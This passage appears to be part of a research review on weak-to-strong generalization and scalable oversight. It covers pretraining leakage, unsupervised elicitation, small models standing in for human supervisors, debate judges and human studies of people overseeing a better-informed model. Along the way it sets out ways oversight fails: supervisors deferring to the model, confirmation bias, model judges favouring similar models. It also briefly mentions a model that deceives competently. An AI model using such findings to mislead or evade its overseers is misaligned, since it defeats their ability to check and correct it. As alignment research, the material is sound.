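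Naive finetuning now seems more likely to be insufficient, because it gained almost nothing in the tests where imitation was easiest. The ranking of methods is also less certain. The confidence loss was far ahead on ordinary questions, but its lead over naive finetuning was smaller than the measurement uncertainty when the prompt included the supervisor's verdict. Methods that didn't help student models that imitated badly might also be worth retrying on ones that imitate well.

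No method in these experiments is close to sufficient for the target case. The confidence loss strengthens whatever the student already leans towards, and in a human simulator that would be its prediction of what people will say.

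## Was the knowledge already visible in the training data?

A student model's existing tendencies depend on its pretraining. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments were pretrained on a great deal of text about their tasks before any supervisor labelled an example. This is pretraining leakage, the second disanalogy they name.

On online forums, for example, the right answer often appears near a science question, so a model must learn to expect that answer to predict forum text well. By the time the weak supervisor labels SciQ, a dataset of science questions, the student has in effect already practised the task on answers written by people.

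A model might instead learn, from running many programs and seeing which ones failed, that a certain design breaks under heavy use, even though no programmer has ever noticed the flaw. The model may avoid the design in its own code, but it has never read a sentence calling the design unsafe. A supervisor's labels would have to connect something the model does with a judgement it has never seen anyone make. Burns and colleagues expect this to be harder, but only as an intuition. It could also be easier, because a model might represent a fact it uses constantly more clearly than one it has only read.

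### Photographs without labels

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment meant to remove the leakage. The task was ImageNet, sorting photographs into categories, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two models pretrained with DINO, a method that uses only images, without category labels, and trains a model to represent different crops of the same picture similarly.

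AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs. The researchers trained a linear probe on the DINO model's activations to match those labels, leaving the model unchanged. They tested the probe on another 10,000 photographs.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

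For ViT-B/8, the calculation is

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.415

ViT-B/8 gained more points than ResNet-50 but recovered a smaller share of the gap, because its ceiling was much further above the weak supervisor. The researchers trained the ViT-B/8 probe for 5 passes over the data and the ResNet-50 probe for 20, without saying why. This makes the two PGRs harder to compare, since longer training can lead a student to copy more of its supervisor's mistakes.

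The experiment shows that weak labels can bring out knowledge that nobody had labelled for the student. But this knowledge was fairly obvious in the data, since a person sorting the same photographs without instructions would probably also group many of them by object. An ability that goes beyond what people can see may be much less prominent in the data.

It is also unclear how much a probe on an image model tells us about finetuning a language model. Burns and colleagues repeated some of their language experiments with probes instead of finetuning and found similar trends at lower accuracy, so using a probe isn't in itself a reason to dismiss the result. However, a probe can only find knowledge that is already in a simple form in the activations. The ceilings in the table also come from probes, so PGR here is measured against what a probe can reach, which may be less than everything the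 model knows, as it was on the language tasks.

A probe also limits what a student can copy, because the student can reproduce AlexNet's mistakes only if a simple function of DINO's activations happens to match them. So the experiment removes the leakage but may leave those mistakes about as hard to imitate as before. In the target case, both advantages could disappear together.

### Learning chess from good players

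Chess falls between the science questions and the photographs. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves, but only games between players rated 1800 or higher, a strong club level. The games include bad moves as well as good ones, while solving a puzzle requires finding the best move. The student was therefore trained on the notation and many good moves, but nobody had marked which moves were best.

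Burns and colleagues tested each model zero-shot, meaning without finetuning, by showing it the moves leading up to a chess puzzle and letting it continue the game. Larger models did better. Some strong students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models did zero-shot.

PGR can be positive despite such a loss because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the strong model 50% before training on the weak labels and 40% after, and the ceiling model 70%. PGR is then 0.4, although the training lowered the strong model's score by 10 points. One plausible explanation for the observed losses is that the strong model initially continues a game as a good player would, and the weak labels teach it to play like a worse one.

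*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo et al., 2025) argues that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision. Some of the chess students fail this test. The test makes sense for a developer deciding whether training on human labels is better than leaving the model alone. But it works only if the developer can get the model to show what it can do without that training. This is easy in chess, where the model only has to continue the game. For a task that nobody has written about, there may be no prompt that works, and almost any training would then look like an improvement.

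### Does leakage flatter prompting?

On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues measured how well models did with prompting alone. The prompt for SciQ told the model to respond with 1 if the proposed answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and some runs added five correctly labeled examples. Most models did poorly, but with five examples the largest did nearly as well as with finetuning on many tasks, so their relevant knowledge was easy to bring out.

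Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning. If they are right, comparisons on familiar tasks make prompting look better than it will be in the target case. They hoped to test this later, but no direct test seems to have appeared. A test would require two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text covered the task, so that researchers could measure how much each method loses without that coverage. The image experiment can't help because DINO models can't be prompted.

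The closest evidence comes from Somerstep and colleagues, who compared plain finetuning with a prompt-based method. In the second method, they showed the strong model several of the weak model's answers, asked it to answer a new question in the same way, and then finetuned it on its own answers. In one task, the strong model had to learn to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model, Falcon 7B, replied in pirate style that it was John Wayne. With other weak answers in its prompt, GPT-3.5 kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman.

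GPT-4o scored the trained students from 1 to 10. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor and GPT-4o-mini as the student, the prompt-based method scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style on questions about common misconceptions. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model scored 3.8 for content and 8.4 for style, so the student learned both the pirate voice and the errors. An imitation of the confidence loss, which mixed the student's own answers into the training data, scored 7.9 for content and 2.4 for style, so the student kept the facts but learned little of the pirate voice.

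In mathematics, plain finetuning often made GPT-3.5 Turbo substantially worse, whereas training on the refined answers improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either method.

These results fit the conjecture, since the internet has plenty of pirate talk and school mathematics, and the method that used prompts did well. But the results would look the same if prompts were better for this purpose on every kind of task, so a developer who ranked methods on such tasks wouldn't know which explanation was right.

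### What pretraining has to supply

Somerstep and colleagues also offer a theory of why their method works, which clarifies the role of leakage. They treat the strong model as a weighted mixture of concepts, such as different personas. The desired behaviour is one of these concepts. The weak model's answers come from the right concept but contain errors, so they show the strong model what kind of answer to give even when they are wrong.

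In this theory, plain finetuning can't remove all of the error. Following the weak labels closely brings in the supervisor's mistakes, and staying close to the original model brings back its tendency to mix in unwanted concepts. Prompting with n weak examples instead lets the model infer which concept they share. The error from choosing a wrong concept shrinks roughly in proportion to

((1 − α) / α) × e^(−nρ)

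where α is the starting weight of the right concept and ρ is larger when the weak examples are more informative. If α is one in a thousand, it takes about 6.9/ρ examples to cancel the starting odds against the concept. If α is one in a million, it takes about 13.8/ρ. A concept that is a thousand times rarer therefore needs only about twice as many examples. If α is zero, no number of examples is enough.

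That is encouraging for knowledge that is merely rare in human text. But the result relies on strong assumptions that the concepts are simple linear functions that don't overlap, and that the model treats the examples as independent evidence. Most importantly, the theory assumes that the right concept is already in the mixture, which is uncertain for knowledge that nobody has written down.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a similar division of skills between the two models. The student has already learned a hard, general skill from its broad pretraining, while the supervisor has learned only an easy, specialised one. For example, a small model that knows a particular language well might teach it to a larger model that reasons better. The student can pick up the easy skill from imperfect labels and combine it with the hard one.

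*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without pretraining. In the paper's model, each input is a long list of random numbers, and the inputs vary more along one direction than along the others. Pretraining finds that direction. The correct answers depend on another direction, which may be close to the first or far from it.

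Without pretraining, the strong model starts from a random direction and learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, when the task is hard and the amount of data grows only in proportion to the length of the inputs. With suitable pretraining, it starts close enough to the truth for training to pull it closer. If r is its distance from the truth, the pull is at least μr, where μ depends on the task, and the supervisor's errors push against it with a strength of at most φ. The pull therefore wins as long as

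r > φ / μ

For three example tasks, the theory guarantees this only if the student starts at most a few degrees from the truth. In simulations, it still happened when the student started as far as about 50 degrees away.

The theorem doesn't show that the student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor. A student identical to its supervisor would match every label, so training wouldn't change it. A supervisor inside the guaranteed region must therefore already lie within φ/μ of the truth, the same distance the theorem guarantees for the student. In the simulations, well-pretrained students did overtake the supervisor, but they fell back towards its level when trained for too long.

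Yao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real language models. They took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained each on a 1-billion-parameter model's judgements of which chat responses were more helpful or harmless. Pythia's first 15 or so snapshots did not benefit from this training. Later ones improved and outperformed the supervisor, and then the gains levelled off.

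The snapshots show that something in pretraining is necessary, but not what. As a model trains on more text, it learns more general ways of representing language, and its training data also includes more examples close to the task. Separating these two effects would require models trained on equal amounts of text about different subjects. Yao and colleagues found that weak-to-strong performance closely followed how well a linear probe could identify the correct answers from each snapshot's activations. This is partly unsurprising, because their students were also linear classifiers on top of unchanged models.

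Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let the student's features change during training. They assume that pretraining has narrowed the search to a small set of directions that includes the right one, but the student still has to learn which one it is. The number of examples it needs then depends on the size of that set, not on the size of the input. In a simulation where pretraining had narrowed the search from 1,024 input dimensions to 128, many of the student's relevant units came close to the right direction within 10,000 steps, and its units for another task did not change.

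After 20 million steps of ordinary finetuning on correct labels, the student had not finished learning the task and had lost much of the other one. The comparison favours weak supervision because the weakly supervised student trained mostly on inputs from the small set, while the other student trained on inputs from everywhere. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student will do the supervisor's task better than the supervisor, because the supervisor's errors limit the student's accuracy. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses its supervisor in that it learns the task and keeps its other abilities.

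The theories all require the student to have learned something substantial in pretraining, but not necessarily a written answer. A concept that the student represents prominently would work as well if it came from photographs or trial and error as from text, and the DINO result is consistent with this. So the danger in the target case is that the knowledge is hard to find inside the model, and a lack of human text on the subject is only one possible reason for that.

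### Leaving out the supervisor

If a student already knows a task well enough, it may not need a supervisor's labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models label the training examples themselves. Their method searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from all the others and few contradict each other. It gives a set of labels D the score

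U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to each label after seeing the other labeled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that are both marked correct, and α sets the balance between the two. The search usually starts with about eight random labels. It then picks one example at a time, gives it the label the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the change only if the score rises. Finally, the researchers finetune the model on its own labels.

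On a test of common misconceptions, a Llama model trained on its own labels reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% after training on correct labels. On checking solutions to school math problems, it reached 77.0% with its own labels and 78.1% with correct ones. On judging which of two chat responses was better, it reached 68.0% with its own labels and 65.5% with labels from crowdworkers.

If a model can work out nearly all of the correct labels for itself, a weak supervisor may do little more than indicate what the task is. A method could then achieve a high PGR on similar tasks without being good at passing on what only the supervisor knows. Wen and colleagues show that their own method can't pass on such knowledge, since it did no better than chance when the "better" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun.

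They also tried a task that the models do far better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the one by the man. Five human annotators judged 100 test pairs and were right about 60% of the time. The model reached about 80% with its own labels, matching its accuracy with correct labels. Prompting it with the annotators' labels didn't bring out its full ability.

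People are bad at inferring a writer's gender from style, so no one could have taught the model to do it by explaining how. But the answers may still have been visible in the pretraining text. Blogs often carry the author's name or mention a husband or wife, and a model that reads enough of them can learn which writing styles go with which gender. A model can therefore do better than any person at a task and still have learned it from data that contained the answers. For such abilities, the leakage in today's experiments may be a smaller disanalogy than Burns and colleagues feared.

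Wen and colleagues consider a narrower worry, that the test questions were in the pretraining data. They point out that the Llama base models scored close to chance before training and that the tasks were in a new format. These are reasonable answers to that worry, but they don't rule out leakage in the broader sense, because a model can be pretrained on thousands of similar questions and still fail until something shows it how to use them.

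In their largest experiment, they trained a reward model on labels from the base version of Claude Sonnet 4 and used it to train a chat assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better for those two subjects. The pretraining text did not include the data for this experiment, but it surely included discussions of what makes an answer helpful or honest.

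### Skills from reinforcement learning

All the models that labelled their own data in that study were base models. Current leading models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining, which may give them abilities that no one demonstrated in their training data.

How much this matters depends on what reinforcement learning adds. Wen and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which base models, given enough attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions. If that holds generally, the training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and experiments on base models still cover most of them. It may not hold for the longer training runs developers have since adopted. Where a model has learned something new from automatic checks, the weak-to-strong results on familiar questions provide little evidence about whether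 human labels could elicit it.

Most studies that combine reinforcement learning with weak supervision address the different problem of how to give a strong model a skill cheaply. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), strong students trained on the written reasoning of weaker models did about as well as models trained with expensive reinforcement learning. Small teacher models that reasoned step by step were more useful than larger ones that did not.

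*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) passes on only what reinforcement learning changed in a small model. The strong model writes an answer, and its reward is based on

log p_after − log p_before

where the two terms are the log probabilities that the small model gives to that text after and before its own reinforcement learning. The small model doesn't have to be the better reasoner, because the strong one learns from the change and not from its answers. *Allspark* (2026) lists several related methods. In all of this work the new skill starts in the weak model, whereas in the target case it would start in the strong one.

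*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports on models trained by reinforcement learning with very few examples, with errors in the rewards, or with rewards the model produced for itself. It reports that success depended on whether a model's written steps supported its answers before training. Llama 3.2 3B failed in all three settings until the researchers gave it further pretraining on the subject and finetuned it on worked reasoning. They made weak supervision succeed by adding more of what Burns and colleagues call leakage.

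The nearest match to the target case is a side experiment in *SwS* (2025), a study of training models on problems they tend to get wrong. The student had already been through a round of reinforcement learning in mathematics, and it still improved when a generally weaker model supplied the answers to new problems. The method dropped problems on which the student never produced the teacher's answer. This removed many wrong answers, because the student rarely made the same mistake as the teacher. But human text covers this kind of mathematics thoroughly, and the teacher may have been better than the student at some topics.

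A better test would use a game invented for the experiment, so that nobody had written about it. Researchers could train a strong model to play it by reinforcement learning and have a weaker player label positions as winning or losing. They could then repeat the experiment with a strong model that had also read a large collection of annotated games. The difference in PGR would measure the effect of leakage on a skill that the strong model certainly had in both cases.

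### Recovery with more and less leakage

Until someone runs such a test, the best available comparison is between Burns and colleagues' results on different tasks, all from plain training on weak labels.

| Task | What pretraining had shown the student | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Similar questions, often with answers | More than 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
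| Chess puzzles | Games by good players, best moves unmarked | From near zero to over 40%, depending on the supervisor |
| Preferences between chat responses | Probably few direct comparisons | Usually about 10% |
| ImageNet | No category labels | 42% and 58% |

The image students recovered about as much as the largest language students, although they should have recovered the least if leakage explained everything. The tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that leakage has no effect, but the claim that students can outperform their supervisors doesn't depend on leakage.

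The size of the gain on language tasks is much less certain. Leakage could raise the ceiling as well as the student's score, so even its effect on PGR is uncertain. It would inflate PGR if it helped a student trained on flawed labels more than one trained on correct labels. This seems likely, because a student trained on correct labels depends less on knowledge from pretraining. Rankings that put a prompt-based method first are also open to doubt.

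The evidence that plain training is insufficient holds up well. Plain training did badly on chat preferences, and in chess it sometimes left a model worse than it was before, even though the model's earlier training data included games by good players. To show that any method is sufficient, researchers would have to test it on knowledge that people lack. The blog experiment came closest to such a test, and the model did better with its own labels than with human labels.

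## Can small models stand in for human supervisors?

Small models wrote most of the labels in the weak-to-strong experiments described so far, and people wrote very few, largely because people are slow and expensive. While Samuel Bowman was setting up sandwiching experiments at Anthropic in 2022, people repeatedly asked him whether a weaker language model could take the non-expert's place. He called this substitution "artificial sandwiching" and tried to work out when it would be informative.

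### What the substitution saves and what it loses

Bowman estimates that a study with human supervisors usually takes several weeks to set up. Researchers have to pilot the procedure, often many times, and a participant may need tens of minutes for a single question. With a model as the supervisor, researchers can test a new idea in a few hours. They can also use any task that some weakened model fails on its own. And they can rerun the same supervisor on the same questions, which doesn't work with people because they remember the answers.

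Bowman's main doubt was that a small and a large version of the same chat assistant probably have no conflict of goals, whereas in sandwiching the model may not be trying to do what the person wants. If the two versions differ only in ability, the small model's best strategy is to ask the large one for the answer and accept it, so the experiment would favour supervisors that defer to the model they are meant to supervise.

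Researchers can create a conflict on purpose, for example by having two strong models debate a question, telling one to defend the wrong answer, and letting the small model judge. But this only works for methods that set models against each other. One reader suggested using chess, where a strong program would advise a weaker player and occasionally recommend a subtly losing move. Another objected that debate leaves out the interesting part, which is getting a strong model to learn what its supervisor wants. That reader proposed giving the small model a goal in a hidden prompt and checking whether the large model ends up pursuing it.

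Bowman thought artificial sandwiching was useful for checking ideas quickly, but he still prioritized human studies. Most plausible ways of aligning AI will involve people at some point, and researchers had little practice at collecting and using human input.

Weak-to-strong experiments avoid the problem of deference, because the small model labels its examples without consulting the large one. The small model is then a fair substitute for a human supervisor if its labels affect a student the way a person's would.

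### The experiment with schoolchildren

Burns and colleagues suggested an experiment that would check this directly, with third-grade pupils (aged eight or nine) as the supervisors. Nobody seems to have published one. The children and a small model would need to label the same questions with about the same accuracy. Otherwise, a difference in PGR might only mean that one set of labels had more mistakes.

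The closest match is the blog task, in which Wen and colleagues prompted a model with human labels for 48 pairs of posts. Only 53.8% of those labels were correct, which helps explain why they didn't bring out the model's full ability. A student model can't learn much from labels that are barely better than guesses, whether they come from a human or a small model.

Wen and colleagues also trained Llama models on labels from GPT-4o, which allows a rough comparison between human and model supervisors. On the blog task, the student trained on GPT-4o's labels reached 77%, so GPT-4o was a far better supervisor than the annotators could have been. On judging which of two chat responses was better, students scored almost the same with GPT-4o's labels (65.2%) as with crowdworkers' labels (65.5%).

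The equal scores on chat responses may be due to GPT-4o's training. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train it limits its judgement of what is helpful. If so, GPT-4o was a good substitute for people because it had learned from them. But GPT-4o is not a small model, and the small models in most weak-to-strong experiments had no comparable training in judging as people do.

### Supervisors who make different mistakes

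Two supervisors with the same accuracy can get different questions wrong, and students gain more from some kinds of mistakes than from others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. For yes-or-no questions, the basic formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

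If two models are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. Students improved more on tasks where their answers had been less similar to the supervisor's before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers accounted for the accuracy gap between the two models, which explains much of the pattern.

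The trained students also correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of it may be luck, since two finetuned copies of the same model will differ on some questions anyway. But if much of it did come from the supervisor, weak labels teach the student some things as well as eliciting what it already knows, and a supervisor whose knowledge differs from the student's has more to teach.

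People learn from living in the world as well as from text, so their mistakes may overlap less with a large model's than a small model's do. If so, weak-to-strong experiments would underestimate what human supervisors could achieve, whereas Burns and colleagues expected imitation saliency to make the experiments overestimate it.

But the two effects can occur together. Goel and colleagues measured similarity before training, and a student whose mistakes initially differ from its supervisor's may still learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes. Human mistakes could also differ from the model's own and still be easy for it to predict. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and Goel and colleagues compared models only with other models. Among 130 public models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

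Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model got 51% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. A human judge would probably not share this bias, but would have others.

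### Human and model judges of debates

Debate experiments have produced the most direct comparisons between human and model supervisors. In debate, two strong models argue for different answers, and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer.

Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later work. In one, Khan and colleagues used both human and model judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) summarise one finding in *Confirmation bias*: judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In the other, Kenton and colleagues replaced the human judges with weak models. They also tried open consultancy, in which the strong model argues for whichever answer it prefers. When they let the strong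 model choose its side in debates as well, debate had no consistent advantage. It helped the weak judges when the strong model had chosen the wrong answer and hurt them when it had chosen the right one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests whether debate can move human and weaker AI judges towards the truth despite their existing beliefs. Debate significantly improved people's accuracy and changed far more of their beliefs from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. For the weaker AI judges, the effect of debate ranged from a significant improvement to a decline.

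A researcher who had tried debate only on small models might therefore have abandoned a method that works for people. This is a problem for artificial sandwiching, which Bowman hoped to use to decide which ideas to test on people.

Human and AI judges also differed when they worked in groups. Weighting votes by confidence brought the largest gains of any way to combine several people's verdicts, but panels of AI judges did no better overall. When all members of a panel were the same model, wrong positions were at least as persuasive as right ones. The overlap that Goel and colleagues measured may be part of the reason, because judges who make the same mistakes can't correct one another by voting.

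Small models also differ from each other as judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did better with a strong consultant than with a weak one when judging claims about COVID-19 and climate, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B was swayed equally by both. In debates, GPT-4o was more sensitive to which side spoke first. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), where models rated the quality of debate speeches, some agreed with human raters as well as the raters agreed with each other. Qwen-7B matched people better than GPT-4o did, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better imitation of a human judge. (These ratings concerned how good a speech was and not whether it was true.)

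### People with a better-informed adviser

The 2022 sandwiching experiment was encouraging because people using the assistant beat the assistant's own best scores by about 10 points. Recchia and colleagues suspected this was partly because the people knew things the assistant didn't, and ran two larger studies with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

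| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192, from an online research platform | 106 freelancers, plus 10 without AI |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48 |
| Basic help | Conversation with the model | The model's written answer, then about 20 minutes of web research |
| Extra help for half of them | The model's arguments for both answers | Research questions suggested by the model |
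| People without AI | 55% | 73%, with web research |
| Model alone | 75% | 75% |
| People with basic help | 69% | 74% |
| People with extra help | 73% | 73% |

In the first study, talking to the model raised people's average accuracy from 55% to 71%, but accepting its answers would have given them 75%. Bowman had worried that a small model with no goals of its own would do best by deferring, and these people would also have done better by deferring.

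The average combines two opposite effects. The model's initial answer was wrong on one question per participant, 192 in total, and participants got 72 of these right. On the other 576 questions, where the model's initial answer was right, they ended up with the wrong answer roughly 100 times. So they caught more than a third of the model's mistakes but lost more answers by doubting it when it was right. That might be an acceptable trade for a supervisor whose main job is to catch dangerous errors.

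Recchia and colleagues read all 72 of those conversations. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the correct answer. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. The rest mostly involved slips and lucky guesses. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently.

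Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly change the human participants' overall accuracy, but it helped them when the model was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had seen the same benefit with weak model judges, so in this respect the weak models were a fair stand-in for people. Unlike the weak models, the human participants did not become less accurate when the model was right.

The second study gave people more time, better pay and web access. The suggested research questions still didn't help, and in the first of two waves of participants they made results slightly worse. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have worked. The ten people who used the web without AI did about as well as everyone else, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who saw the model's answers.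 But the group was small, and two others in it did very badly.

People also became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. This happened even to those who stood to earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer can still contain many true statements, and people may have gained confidence each time they confirmed one. The same could happen to a reviewer who knows that a coding model is usually right and checks its work one function at a time.

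### Why the 2022 participants did better

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data. On the exam questions (MMLU), participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. A second dataset from the same researchers showed a larger difference in the same direction. If careful questioning had produced the gains, one might expect more messages before correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they didn't.

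Hard questions would produce the same pattern, since people presumably ask more about them and still get more wrong. But other differences between the studies support the explanation. Without help, the 2022 participants scored 57% on MMLU's four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. The 55% in the later study is barely above the 50% that guessing gives with two options. The earlier participants therefore had much more knowledge of their own to combine with the assistant's. They also answered 100 questions with feedback, which gave them far more chances to learn where the assistant fails.

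The explanation does not cover the reading task, QuALITY, where people could check claims against the story and the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. In the target case, supervisors will sometimes have a text or a running program to check, but they are unlikely to know many relevant facts that the model lacks.

Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that fits this account. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, as sandwiching requires, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

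In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method beat open consultancy. Their own experiments used models from 2023. With a stronger model, judges who deferred to it would score even higher, which would make deference harder to beat.

They also tried to get models to imitate their best human supervisors. For the first study, they showed GPT-3.5 one participant's conversation at a time and told it to follow that person's approach on new questions. The best of these prompts raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, apparently because long exchanges gave the model more steps in which to reconsider. After the second study, they finetuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two top scorers had done their research. The finetuned model did no better than GPT-4o did when simply asked the questions.

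### A sandwich made of models

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used sandwiching for a more open-ended task, in which someone who can't program wants a website but can describe it only in a sentence or two. Their system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". After each group of questions, the system revises the remaining ones to fit the answers. At the end, a model writes a detailed requirements document.

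The score is the share of the user's intended requirements that appear in the document. Over 37 test cases, the results were:

| Model writing the document | Coding tool that asks nothing | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54%. That figure is for Gemini and is measured against free conversation, which had made Gemini's documents worse than asking no questions. Compared with the coding tool, the improvement is 19%. For Claude it is about 4%.

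DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, simulated these non-expert users, and another model, Qwen3-235B, played the expert who scored the document. Language models therefore filled all three layers of the sandwich in the main results. The setup is close to what Bowman's reader had asked for, because the simulated user has a hidden goal that the model it talks to has to discover. But the simulator had the complete list of requirements from the start. A person who wants a website may have no opinion on most of these requirements until they see the result, and may then change their mind.

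Zhou and colleagues checked the simulator against real interactions. They also hired one non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The documents came closer to the assigned requirements as the non-expert answered more questions. The non-expert did not try the other two methods, so there is no evidence yet from human users that the tree of questions works better than an ordinary conversation.

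In a further experiment, they trained the model that asks the questions. Rewarding it only for avoiding "don't care" replies raised the average score from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding rewards based on the intended requirements raised it to 0.559. The simulated non-expert's reactions were therefore useful for training, but less so than a comparison with the right answer.

### When no expert is better than the model

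The sandwiching experiments that Bowman and colleagues described need experts who outperform the model. As of late 2026, models outperform experts on some tasks. *Trust Functions* cites this as a reason why developers can no longer assume that human supervision is reliable. It is also a problem for the experiments, because if a model gives better medical advice than the doctors who check it, either the advice or the doctors could be wrong when they disagree.

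As models catch up with experts, sandwiching experiments come closer to the target case, but researchers lose their means of scoring the results. They could go back to older models that experts still outperform, but the findings would be about systems that developers no longer use. This makes artificial sandwiching more attractive, because researchers can always find a weak enough supervisor and can choose questions with known answers.

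Some answers are on record even though no expert could work them out. In the blog task, for example, the bloggers had stated their own gender. Mathematics is a more important example. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it can confirm an AI's proof that no mathematician could have found. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

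Researchers could use a proof checker to run a sandwiching experiment with professional mathematicians as the non-experts. The mathematicians would judge an AI's arguments in ordinary prose, with whatever help the method allows, and the researchers would compare their verdicts with the proof checker's results on formal versions of the same arguments. The model would be better at mathematics than everyone supervising it, as in the target case, but the researchers would still have ground truth. Few other subjects have anything like a proof checker, and a method that works on proofs might not work on medical advice or a company's plans.

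### Which conclusions depend on the substitute

Replacing people with small models weakens rankings of methods more than other findings. Debate helped people but had mixed effects on weaker AI judges, so a ranking based on model judges could be wrong for human ones. Rankings of training methods may have the same problem. The advantage of the confidence loss, for example, depends on the supervisor's mistakes, but no one has compared training methods using labels from people and labels from an equally accurate small model.

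Estimates of how much of the gap a student recovers are also unreliable as predictions for human supervisors, and they could be too high or too low. Human mistakes may differ more from the student's own than a small model's mistakes do, which would increase recovery, but they may also be easier for the student to predict, which would reduce it.

Students can outperform the small models that supervise them, but no one has tested whether they would also outperform human supervisors who are equally far behind them. The corresponding claim for sandwiching, that people can outperform the model they consult, has narrowed since 2022 to cases where people have knowledge or evidence of their own to add. The human studies strengthen the case that simple assistance is insufficient, since 298 people with a model's help did no better on average than the model alone. Showing that a method is sufficient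 would require tests with people, however well the method had worked with small models in their place.

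## Do high scores on tidy test tasks carry over to harder ones?

Even if a supervisor's labels were just like a person's, an experiment could still be misleading because its questions are too convenient. For example, when one answer made up more than 55% of a yes-or-no language dataset, Burns and colleagues dropped examples at random until both answers were equally common.

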